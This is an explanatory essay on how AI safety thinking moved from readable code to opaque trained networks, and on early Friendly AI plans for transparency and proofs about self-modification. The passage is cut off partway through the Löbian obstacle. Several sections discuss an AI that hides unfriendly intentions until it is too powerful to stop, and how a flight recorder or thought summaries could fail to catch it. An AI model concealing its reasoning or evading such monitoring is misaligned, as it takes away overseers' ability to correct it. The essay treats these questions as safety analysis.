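# Readable Code and Opaque Neural Networks: How AI Safety Lost an Assumption and Moved Its Proofs

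## What is the difference between written code and trained weights?

A programmer writes an ordinary computer program as text, in a language such as Python or C, and a computer carries out the instructions. An artificial neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also runs on a computer, but most of what it does depends on a very large collection of numbers that no programmer wrote. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs are close to what its developers want.

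From about 2000 to 2014, a small group of writers on AI risk planned for what Eliezer Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. The group centred on Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They assumed that the designers of a Friendly AI would write and understand its code and its goals. The most capable systems turned out to be trained neural networks, which raises the question of what became of the early case for safety, including how far people can understand such a network and what they can still prove about it.

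### Source code, specification and proof

Source code is the program text that people write and read. Another program, usually a compiler, translates it into a binary, which contains the machine instructions that the processor executes. Few people can read a binary easily.

The absolute value of a number x is its distance from zero, so the absolute value of 5 is 5 and the absolute value of -3 is 3. Source code to compute it fits on one line.

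```
if x < 0 then -x else x
```

Anyone who knows what "if" means can see what this line does and why it works. One case removes the sign from negative numbers, and the other handles everything else. Older AI systems were often readable in this way. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the simplified example of an aircraft autopilot made of rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it" and "if the plane banks left, roll a little to the right." After a bad flight, an engineer can find the rule that fired.

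Reading a program and finding it sensible is not enough to know that it is correct. For that, a programmer first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. One specification for an absolute value function is that its result is never negative. The programmer could put this in a comment next to the code, but Koenig and Leino point out in *A Guide to Dafny* that nothing guarantees that the comment is true, or that the next person to change the code will update the comment to match.

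Formal verification closes that gap by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, the programmer writes the specification as a formula beside the code, and Dafny's software searches for a proof that the formula holds for every possible input. For the absolute value, the proof has two short cases. If x is negative, then -x is positive, and if x is not negative, the program returns x itself. When the search fails, either the code conflicts with the formula or a proof exists that the software could not find.

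Testing gives a much weaker guarantee than proof. Suppose a programmer writes x + 2 where the absolute value of x should be. For the input -1 the result is 1, which is correct, so a tester who tried only -1 would pass the program. The program is wrong for every other integer, and an attempt to prove it correct would fail at once.

A proof shows only that a program satisfies the formula, though, and the formula may allow wrong programs. For example, a program that always returns 0 also satisfies "the result is never negative". The Dafny guide therefore strengthens the specification: the result y must not be negative, and y must equal either x or -x, which only the absolute value satisfies. The guide acknowledges that programmers no longer have to write code without mistakes but do have to write specifications without mistakes. This is worthwhile for the absolute value, because its formula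 is short and everyone agrees on it, but nobody has such a formula for much of what people want from software.

### The same function as a network

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually together with a constant, the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0:

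ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the network's input and its final output are called hidden layers. The numbers that the units produce as the network processes an input are called activations. After training, the activations change with each input while the weights stay fixed.

The absolute value needs two hidden units:

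|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)

Unit A has an input weight of 1 and unit B has an input weight of -1. Both have an output weight of 1 and every bias is 0, so the network's output is the sum of their activations. For x = -3, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Unit | Input weight × x | Activation after ReLU | Activation × output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × (-3) = -3 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| B | (-1) × (-3) = 3 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

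The output is 0 + 3 = 3. For x = 5, unit A gives 5 and unit B gives 0.

This network computes what the line of source code computes, and a person can read it. Unit A handles positive numbers and unit B handles negative ones, like the two branches of the "if". But it is readable because it is tiny and someone set its weights by hand with the formula in mind. The four numbers 1, -1, 1 and 1 contain no "if" and nothing about negative numbers, so the reader has to supply both.

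Nor are these the only weights that would do. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) uses another identity, |x| = 2·ReLU(x) - x. A ReLU unit cannot pass on a negative x, so the paper adds a constant large enough to keep the unit's total above zero and subtracts the constant again afterwards. If x always lies between -10 and 10, for instance, the network can be

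|x| = 2·ReLU(x) - ReLU(x + 10) + 10

which for x = -3 gives 0 - 7 + 10 = 3. There are two hidden units again, and the answers on that range are identical, but most people who met these weights without the formula would need a minute with pencil and paper to see what they were for.

### How training sets the weights

In practice, developers find the weights by gradient descent, a method that begins with more or less random weights and improves them in small steps. Nobody works the weights out from a formula, and for most tasks, such as continuing a paragraph of English, no formula exists.

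A single weight is enough to show the method. Suppose the two-unit network is correct except that unit B has an input weight of -0.5 where it should have -1. The developers supply an example, the input -3 with the desired output 3. The network's output is 1.5. A formula called the loss turns the error into a single number, here the square of the difference, (1.5 - 3)² = 2.25. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose a little:

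slope = 2 × (output - target) × x = 2 × (-1.5) × (-3) = 9

The slope is positive, so lowering the weight will reduce the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the slope, called the learning rate, from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is -0.5 - 0.05 × 9 = -0.95. On the same example, the network now outputs 2.85, and the loss falls to 0.0225. A second step moves the weight to -0.995, and further steps bring it as close to -1 as needed.

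People chose the example, the loss, the learning rate and the number of units, but nobody typed in the weight of -1, which was calculated from those choices. The method is named after the gradient, which is the list of such slopes, one for every weight. Training a large network means repeatedly computing that list for billions of weights and adjusting them all together, using a huge number of examples.

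Gradient descent sometimes finds the same solution a person would write by hand. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained a small network with six hidden units to compute the absolute value of three separate inputs. Training reduced the squared error on random inputs between -1 and 1, some of them set to zero. The network started with no pairs of units in place, but after training it had one pair for each input, with one unit computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(-x), just as in the handwritten version. The only difference was in the scale of the weights, which can vary because doubling a unit's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the result unchanged.

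That result is encouraging, but the case was very easy. The researchers knew which function to look for and had only six units to inspect, exactly the number that the method of pairs requires. When they gave a network a hundred inputs and only forty hidden units, and made nonzero inputs rare enough, every unit handled a mixture of inputs.

A number set by training can still be readable. Rudner and Toner describe a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. It multiplies age by one learned number and schooling by another, so anyone can see how much an extra year of school adds to the prediction. Each number multiplies a quantity that already has a name. In a deep network, which has many layers, a typical weight connects two hidden units, neither of which comes with a name.

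### Three things people call "the AI's code"

When someone asks to see an AI's code, there are three things they might mean.

The *training program* reads the examples, carries out gradient descent and saves the weights. The *program that runs the model*, which engineers call inference code, loads those weights, takes in a user's text, does the multiplications and additions, and returns an answer. The *weights* are a file of numbers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, makes a similar distinction in its definition of open-source AI. It lists the complete source code for training and running the system under "code", and lists the parameters, meaning the weights and similar settings, separately. To call a system open source under this definition, developers must release both, along with detailed information about the training data.

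Both programs are ordinary software, and they can be short. In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy published a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. He says the file contains the whole algorithm and that everything larger systems add is for efficiency. His earlier project nanochat is closer to a real product. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts it at around 8,000 lines, including a web interface, and reports that it can train a model that more or less holds a conversation in about four hours, on about $100 of rented computing. A competent programmer could read the 200 lines in an afternoon and learn exactly how training works, but would still have little idea how the trained model would answer a given question.

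The absolute-value network shows why. A program that runs any network of its shape needs only one working line, where w stands for the two input weights and v for the two output weights:

```
output = v1 * relu(w1 * x) + v2 * relu(w2 * x)
```

With input weights 1 and -1 and output weights 1 and 1, this line computes the absolute value of x. If the second output weight is -1 instead, it returns x unchanged, and if that weight is 0, it computes ReLU. The program's text is identical in all three cases, so a person who read only the program could not tell which function it computes.

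So the behaviour lies mostly in the weights. The program that runs a language model also settles some things, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and developers commonly place standing instructions in front of the user's text. But a company that lost its weights would lose the model, even if it still had all its software. California's law on the largest AI developers, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. It also requires those developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against tampering and theft.

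If the weights determine the network's behaviour, they might be thought of as a program in an awkward format. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah develops this comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He likens the weights to a compiled binary, the network's architecture (its arrangement of units and layers) to the processor that executes the binary, and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. On this view, someone trying to understand a network is like an engineer who has a binary but no source code. Engineers can reverse-engineer even large binaries, but the process is slow.

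Olah himself points out a limit to the comparison that matters for the early theorists' assumption. An ordinary binary was compiled from source code that somebody wrote, with named variables and a design that its programmers could explain. Training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, with "never anything like source code in the middle", as Olah puts it in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, so no readable version of a trained network exists until researchers produce one.

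Code and weights also differ in how reliably they can be rebuilt. Software engineers can set up a build so that the same source code reliably produces the same binary, which lets outsiders confirm that a program in use came from the published source. Large language models currently offer no such assurance. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, even a system's developers find its training hard to replicate reliably.

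## What did early Friendly AI theorists expect to see inside an AI?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out a design for a safe AI that nobody had built. The AI's goals come with reasons that people can follow. It can also read and rewrite its own program, which limits what people can learn by reading that program.

### Goals and the reasons for them

The AI in this design has one *supergoal*, which it pursues for its own sake. The supergoal is Friendliness, roughly helping people and not harming them. Everything else it pursues is a *subgoal*, desirable only because the AI predicts it will lead to the supergoal. For example, self-improvement is a subgoal because a more capable AI could do more good later, provided it was still Friendly.

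Yudkowsky calls this a "cleanly Friendly" goal system. Friendliness never has to overrule a competing goal, because the AI has no reason to pursue a goal that does not lead to Friendliness. Programmers may want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself, but he warns them against the shortcut of making self-improvement a second supergoal. He tells them to work out why they want the AI to improve itself and give it the same reason, so that its chain of reasons matches their own.

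A young AI would not see all of these reasons for itself, so its programmers would supply some as *affirmations*, statements of the form "B leads to A, and A is desirable, so do B." The AI would treat an affirmation as evidence and weigh it using Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should change a belief. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers affirm that curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI initially gives this a 10% probability and has expectations about what its programmers would say if it were true or false. Yudkowsky spreads these probabilities over 100,000 equally likely possible worlds.

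| | Programmers say it does | Programmers say it does not | Programmers say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries | 9,000 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Curiosity does not lead to discoveries | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 | 90,000 |

When the programmers say that curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI can rule out every world outside the first column of numbers. That leaves 9,009 worlds, and the statement is true in 9,000 of them, so its probability rises from 10% to 99.9%. Yudkowsky admits that he made up the numbers. The probability rises so much because the statement is false in only 9 of the remaining worlds, which reflects the AI's belief that its programmers almost never affirm something false. That belief would be wrong if the programmers were careless or dishonest.

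Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the AI's architecture and the AI to learn a good part of its contents. It would learn much of what Friendliness requires by asking its programmers about particular cases and generalising from their answers. One of his diagrams has a box labelled "Fulfill user requests", but he cautions that the AI need not contain any single item corresponding to the box. The goal might be a complex of memories and experiences, and the diagram resembles the AI's thoughts only as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. Someone looking for the goal inside the AI might therefore have to recognise it across many memories.

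### An AI that rewrites its own program

Yudkowsky calls an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself a *seed AI*. It has full access to its own source code. An early version might only change bits of its code blindly, while a mature one could alter anything it could see in the computer's memory.

This limits what anyone can learn by reading the code. An engineer can predict what an autopilot will do from its rules because those rules stay in place, but a seed AI may replace its own. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Writing the source code is not thought control." He argues that if programmers want the AI to crave ice cream, writing the craving into the code will have no lasting effect unless typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard would produce the same result. A mature AI would treat either the code or the typed sentence as evidence of what its programmers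 think it should want, and would remove the craving if it saw no good reason for it.

Yudkowsky rejected fixed prohibitions in the style of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics because an AI able to change its goals has to endorse them, or they will not last. In 2001 he argued that an AI that wants to be Friendly can predict that adding an unfriendly goal would lead to unfriendly results, so it has a reason not to add one. MIRI later looked for mathematical proofs that a goal would survive such rewriting.

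He applied the same reasoning to inspection. The AI was never to hide its actions or thinking from its programmers, and it was to understand the reason for this rule. The programmers would make the AI more Friendly by observing it, comparing its idea of Friendliness with their own better one, and correcting it. Hiding would interfere with this process, so a Friendly AI should see hiding as a mistake. An AI that understood this could also recognize forms of hiding that nobody had listed, such as showing its programmers accurate data in a misleading format.

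But an AI whose goals have already gone wrong has no such reason to be open, and Yudkowsky conceded that it probably would not care about the rule. He thought the rule was useful mainly before then, while the AI was still Friendly and could help its programmers build safeguards against what it might become.

### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky most feared a failure here that happened late, in an AI clever enough to realise that its programmers would now want to correct it. Its best plan would be to keep acting Friendly and conceal the change until it was too powerful to stop. If nobody was looking when it decided to hide, every later inspection would find an AI that seemed normal.

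In section 5.3.7 he proposes a "flight recorder". It relies on deterministic hardware, on which the same state and the same input always lead to the same next state. Engineers can save the starting state and log everything that comes in from outside, including every change the programmers make to the code, with the exact clock tick at which it arrived. If they rerun the machine from that state and feed in each input at the same tick, it goes through all the same states, so they don't need to save every state the first time.

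A program with only one number in memory shows why the timing of inputs matters. Suppose the number starts at 1, and at each tick the program doubles it and then adds whatever a user has typed. If the user types 3 at the second tick, the number becomes 2, then 7, then 14. If the log wrongly records the 3 at the first tick, the rerun gives 5, 10 and 20, and every state in the rerun is wrong.

A complete rerun would confirm that nothing had reached the AI except what was in the log. Yudkowsky thought it more important that inspectors could take as long as they liked to search for the one moment, however brief, when the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions" appears. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to evade both existing tools and any tools people might later invent and use on its old states.

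The recorder must be running by the time the AI first has access to its own source code. It must capture the inputs before the AI can tamper with them and write them to storage that nobody can erase. The inspectors must use tools the AI has never touched. Confirming every input would also require recording any earlier AI that passed material on to this one, "especially concepts, memories, neural networks, or other non-human-readable material". So in 2001 Yudkowsky already classed neural networks as something people could not read, and he allowed that a Friendly AI might contain some.

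Rerunning an AI from the start would also take as much computing as the AI had used so far, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. Saving occasional snapshots of the AI's state would reduce this, because a rerun could start from the nearest snapshot. Even so, Yudkowsky thought that only very large and well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and that the Singularity Institute was unlikely to be one of them at first. He expected a recorder to reduce anxiety far more than risk, but thought it would reduce risk enough to be worth having if the money was available.

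Engineers could rebuild an AI's past state even if they could not read it. With deterministic hardware, they could recompute a neural network's activations if they had recorded its weights, inputs and any random choices. Finding the moment when an AI decides to hide something is harder, because inspectors have to recognise that decision in the contents of a computer's memory, and they could have a perfect copy of the memory without knowing how to do that. Yudkowsky's reliance on future tools is in effect a bet that people will get better at recognising such decisions.

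His cheaper alternative, the "poor man's flight recorder", does some of the recognising in advance. While the AI is still Friendly, it and its programmers build a subsystem that automatically summarises its thoughts in a form people can read and writes the summaries to storage that the AI cannot alter. If the AI later decides to hide something, the decision should be on record before the hiding starts. Yudkowsky gives three conditions for this to work:

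- The wish to hide must be visible at the level of detail that the subsystem records.
- A person using trusted tools must be able to recognise it as a wish to hide.
- The subsystem must record it before the AI can plan and carry out the hiding.

Any of the three could fail. A summary of the AI's broad plans may leave out a wish that shows up only in the details. The summary may include the wish but describe it in words that sound innocent, or the AI may interfere with the subsystem first, so that the record shows nothing wrong. Yudkowsky recommended the less demanding version only as better than nothing. He describes the thoughts to be summarised as structures of active symbols, so he expected the AI to contain something that could be translated into words fairly directly. Some developers now read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, for much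 the same purpose.

### Was transparency a forecast or a requirement?

The early theorists may have been predicting that the first advanced AIs would be readable, or they may have been claiming that an AI must be readable to be safe. The success of neural networks refuted the prediction. It is bad news for anyone who holds the second view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because they can believe that safe AIs must be readable and still expect most AIs to fail that requirement.

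In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wants designers to make the AI as open as they can and still be ready for it to be opaque. He sorts his assumptions into conservative and nonconservative, using the words as an engineer would. An engineer designing a toll bridge is being conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, whereas a conservative estimate of the bridge's income would assume few cars. Among the nonconservative assumptions, which a careful designer should not rely on, he puts "human-observable cognition", which would let people know for certain that the AI was Friendly. The conservative assumption is that the AI's thinking is opaque and that it would probably succeed in hiding unfriendly thoughts if it tried.

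This list also includes "self-opaque neural nets", surprisingly on the nonconservative side. An AI made of networks it could not read would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals, which would make its programmers' job easier. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to prepare for an AI that understood its own goals completely, even though people might not.

He took a stricter line a few years later, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) starts from a result in the theory of computation that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it performs a given task, even one as simple as multiplication. Yet engineers can make chips that multiply reliably, because they deliberately use designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise only have to design one bridge that will hold 30-ton vehicles, and they can leave a margin for safety.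 They don't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure would hold the same load.

If this is right, people can vouch for an AI only if they chose a design they could understand. He describes neural networks as opaque and hard to make transparent, and notes that their developers were not thinking about Friendly AI. He did not think researchers could add Friendliness to a finished design. However, the theorem supports a weaker conclusion. It rules out a method that works on every program, but leaves open how much researchers could establish about one particular network given enough time.

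The same draft contains evidence on the forecast. Yudkowsky describes a path to global catastrophe in which researchers pile up working algorithms until they have an intelligent program, without deeply understanding how the whole thing works, and believe on no good grounds that it will be friendly. He presumably thought this was possible, since he warned of it. A little earlier, though, he likens people who once expected intelligence from networks trained by backpropagation (the usual way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent) to alchemists who expected to turn lead into gold.

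The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's chapter had misunderstood his work when it presented that work as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) explains that he had used reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to act so as to gain reward, as a general framework for describing an AI. He thought Yudkowsky had mistaken this framework for one particular kind of neural network. Yudkowsky told him in correspondence that he did not think reinforcement learning was adequate for intelligence anyway, which is a claim about what will work as well as about what is safe.

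Yudkowsky gave his fullest statement in December 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", one of his posts, opens with a conversation he remembers. A man asks whether he is using neural networks for his AI, and Yudkowsky replies that he emphatically is not. The man protests that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answers that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Even if someone could build an AI that way, he says, they would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome, and for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

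The post then lists five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to grow so complex that it becomes intelligent.
3. Load a computer with an enormous number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and copy it part by part.
5. Evolve an AI by imitating natural selection.

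Yudkowsky grants that copying a brain and imitating evolution would both work eventually, though imitating evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. He does not say the same of running neural networks on big computers, the approach closest to what actually happened. In another post that autumn, he complained that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but added that no particular conclusion followed from this.

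These writings state the requirement firmly but the forecast only loosely. Yudkowsky never predicted that the first powerful AI would be transparent, and he warned more than once that it might not be. But he plainly did not expect it to be a neural network, and he left neural networks out when he named methods that would work without understanding.

By 2013, people at MIRI could see a tension between safety and capability. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, reviewed the engineering literature in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He found a common view that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and that being able to inspect the system allows further checks. But many of the most useful methods were also among the least transparent. Logic-based systems, in which people write down the AI's knowledge as precise statements, were usually easier to inspect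 than statistical ones but much less widely used.

In one passage he quotes, Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare neural networks with decision trees. It may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, a complicated neural network reached a judgment. A decision tree is much easier to audit. It is a branching series of questions, such as whether a loan applicant has a steady income or has missed a payment before, and an auditor can follow the branches that led to a refusal. Training can produce either one, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not objecting to learning itself.

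Muehlhauser was less sure that this advantage would last as systems grew. A logical AI with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he did not know which would be easier with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something. He also noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept might be no more transparent than a large neural network. If so, the older methods were readable partly because they were small. Nobody could keep a decision tree with a million branches in their head, even though it is made of plain questions.

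He still thought the common view suggested putting disproportionate effort into transparent methods and into making opaque methods more transparent. Some researchers were already trying to extract readable rules from neural networks, though he described their techniques as fairly primitive.

### How the claims have fared

The case for a readable AI combines the claims that opaque methods are unsafe, that they will not be the first to reach general intelligence, and that some transparent method could reach it instead. People often treat these as a single claim, but each could be true without the others.

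The claim about who would build general intelligence first has held up worst. People still dispute whether any current system counts as generally intelligent, but neural networks have come much closer than any method whose workings people can read. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledge that attempts to understand intelligence ran into years of dead ends, while the field made progress by finding ways to "grow" AIs.

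Some commenters on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had seen this possibility. One replied that not every problem has to yield to insight, and guessed that AI might involve a great deal of parameter tweaking that nobody understood. When the user MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reposted the essay for discussion, another reader objected that people can build things they do not understand, and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives.

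The objection is correct, and it refutes the claim, in the summary printed with the repost, that anyone who wants to make real progress must truly understand what they are making. The original post is harder to refute. Yudkowsky wrote there that the belief that one could build an AI without understanding intelligence was "not necessarily false". He complained that the builders could not predict what their method would do, so a method does not meet his requirement just by performing well.

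Hanson's forecast was no better. In the same debate, he called it "pure fantasy" that someone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He was closer to right in thinking that an AI would also have to inherit much of what humanity already knows, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human-written text.

Whether opaque methods are unsafe is still an open question, partly because the claim has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, which Yudkowsky argued in 2008, is that people who do not understand how an AI works cannot be confident that it will behave well. This has held up fairly well, although testing does provide some confidence, as Muehlhauser's survey allowed. The stronger form is that an opaque AI, if powerful enough, will probably do great harm. Not knowing what an AI will do does not by itself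 show that it will be harmful, so the stronger form needs a further argument about which goals such an AI is likely to have. Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply one in their book.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence is intelligible in principle, though they do not claim to have found a transparent route, and nobody has shown that one exists. One of their four reasons is that claims that something is beyond understanding have a very poor record in science. They cite the physicist Lord Kelvin, who in 1903 still believed that living things depended on a special vital principle. They also point to regularities in intelligence. The brains that once chipped stone axes went on to invent nuclear reactors, which suggests a common mechanism rather than a separate trick for each task. Human minds also show regularities that science has yet to explain. For example, some patients with amnesia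 tell the same joke in the same words again and again, apparently because the same calculation is running each time.

Their remaining reason is that people already understand some of it. Computer science has precise answers to questions that once sounded purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Another example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote its program by hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares say its principles are fully understood, even though it played better than any human. Deep Blue is their best evidence that a highly capable program can have readable code, but it could only play chess. The early theorists needed readable code in a system that could do almost anything, and no one has built such a system.

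The other reasons make it plausible that a science of intelligence is possible, but they help less with a particular AI that somebody has already trained. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a system like ChatGPT may have no complete and short description, since the machinery behind one behaviour might be repeated in a thousand places. They compare intelligence to fire, which scientists understand even though nobody can look at a log and predict which piece of wood will become the first ember to float away. The flight recorder was meant to find a single decision at a single moment in one machine, which is more like predicting the ember. Yudkowsky's bridge example suggests a reply, but only for people who chose the design of their system, as an engineer does when guaranteeing that a bridge will carry 30 tons without predicting how every bolt will behave.

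Hanson also objected, in the comments on the 2008 post, that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that anyone relying on insight should ask how many insights they will need and how often such insights come. He did not find the record so far encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then, separately, whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. The defence he and Soares gave in 2025 concerns whether the insights exist. Their only comment on how long the search might take is that humanity is nowhere near finding them.

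## What were mathematical proofs meant to guarantee?

Early Friendly AI work has a reputation for seeking a mathematical proof that an AI would behave well in the world. Muehlhauser tried to correct that reputation in 2013, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. People often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but Muehlhauser could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase. If Yudkowsky ever had used it, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure that would give people more confidence in it, not proofs about what it would do in the physical world.

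Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In 2014 Muehlhauser added several passages that a reader had pointed out to him, including one from an October 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. In a clearer post that December, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted programmers to create a mind that could make "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and that he could see no other way to aim precisely enough to get a Friendly AI.

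The proofs were meant to cover the changes an AI makes to its own program. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an AI that wants to be Friendly has a reason not to give itself unfriendly goals. But an AI that wants to keep its goals could still damage them through a faulty edit to the code that stores or interprets them.

### How small risks add up

A seed AI might rewrite itself a very large number of times. If each of n changes has an independent chance p of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one of them does so is

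1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

Even with a failure rate of one in a million per change, which most engineers would welcome, the chance of at least one failure over a million changes is 1 - 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Over three million changes, it is about 95%.

Keeping the total risk over a million changes to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million per change. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because engineers would need about 300 million consecutive tests without a failure to be 95% confident of it. The tests would also have to resemble the changes the AI was going to make.

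Yudkowsky gave this argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing a technical paper on his research with Marcello Herreshoff. He concluded that statistical testing does not suit changes that could cause a catastrophe. His example of such testing was an evolutionary algorithm that scores programs by their average performance on a set of problems.

Proofs carry a different kind of risk. Suppose the AI uses the same axioms to prove that each change is safe, and a simple program checks every step. If the axioms are true, everything the AI proves from them is true, however long the proof. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, the risk from this source is still 1% after a million changes, because every change relies on the same axioms. Muehlhauser quotes a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky called this the critical property of proof: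 "There are no independent sources of failure." He was not claiming certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

The 63% figure was calculated using the same risk for every change. If the risk were 1% at the first change and fell tenfold with each one after that, the total risk would never exceed about 1.1%. The risk might fall this way if an AI kept getting better at checking its own changes, but its programmers would need some reason to expect such a fast decline.

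In 2005, Yudkowsky used computer chips as a comparison. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers (64 binary digits each) has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. A short proof can cover every pair in two steps. The first step is to show that the part of the circuit that adds a single pair of digits is correct, which takes eight cases, for two digits and a carry. The second is to show that if the circuit gets the first k digits and the carry right, it also gets the next digit right.

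An intermediate statement like the one about the first k digits is called a lemma. According to Yudkowsky, no known algorithm could prove a whole processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but computers can verify the proof if people choose the lemmas. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could choose the lemmas needed to prove its own rewrites correct. He admitted that this was a lot to require, but pointed out that the goal was to design an AI.

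He thought proof might work for an AI's early self-modifications because they would take place inside a processor, and processors are deterministic. Proving that the AI's next plan will do people good would require reliable axioms for hospitals, weather and politics, and nobody has those.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a program that changes itself only after a proof justifies the change. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel and described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

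The machine starts with two parts. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning method and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which has axioms describing four things:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory;
- the machine's whole initial program, including the proof searcher;
- whatever is known about the environment;
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine is supposed to achieve.

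A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

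"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but would rule out a better rewrite that the searcher would otherwise soon find, with an expected reward of 150. Leaving the program alone then has an expected reward of nearly 150, so if the axioms are true, the searcher cannot prove that the first rewrite is better. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and the way it initially searches for proofs.

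The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and one of these could be that a particular rewrite is useful. Perhaps more often, a proof exists but is too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber was not troubled by the first limit. He argued that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof, because they worked when tried.

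Schmidhuber wanted an optimal problem solver, and his guarantee applies to whatever utility function the machine is given. If the axioms specify the wrong goal, the machine will get provably better at pursuing it.

### The Löbian obstacle

Some rewrites are easy to reason about. To replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one, a machine has to prove that both return the same lists. Approving a new program that will itself make decisions by finding proofs is much harder, because the machine needs a reason to trust those proofs.

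Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this case. They called their agents *tiling agents* because each one approves a successor that closely resembles it and has similar goals, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Call the first agent A. It reasons in a theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and it takes an action only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A cannot work out in advance everything B will do, since an agent that could do so would have little need of B. So A has to reason about B in general terms:

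1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. A wants to prove, in T, that whatever B does will be safe.
3. A therefore has to prove, in T, the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action B might take.

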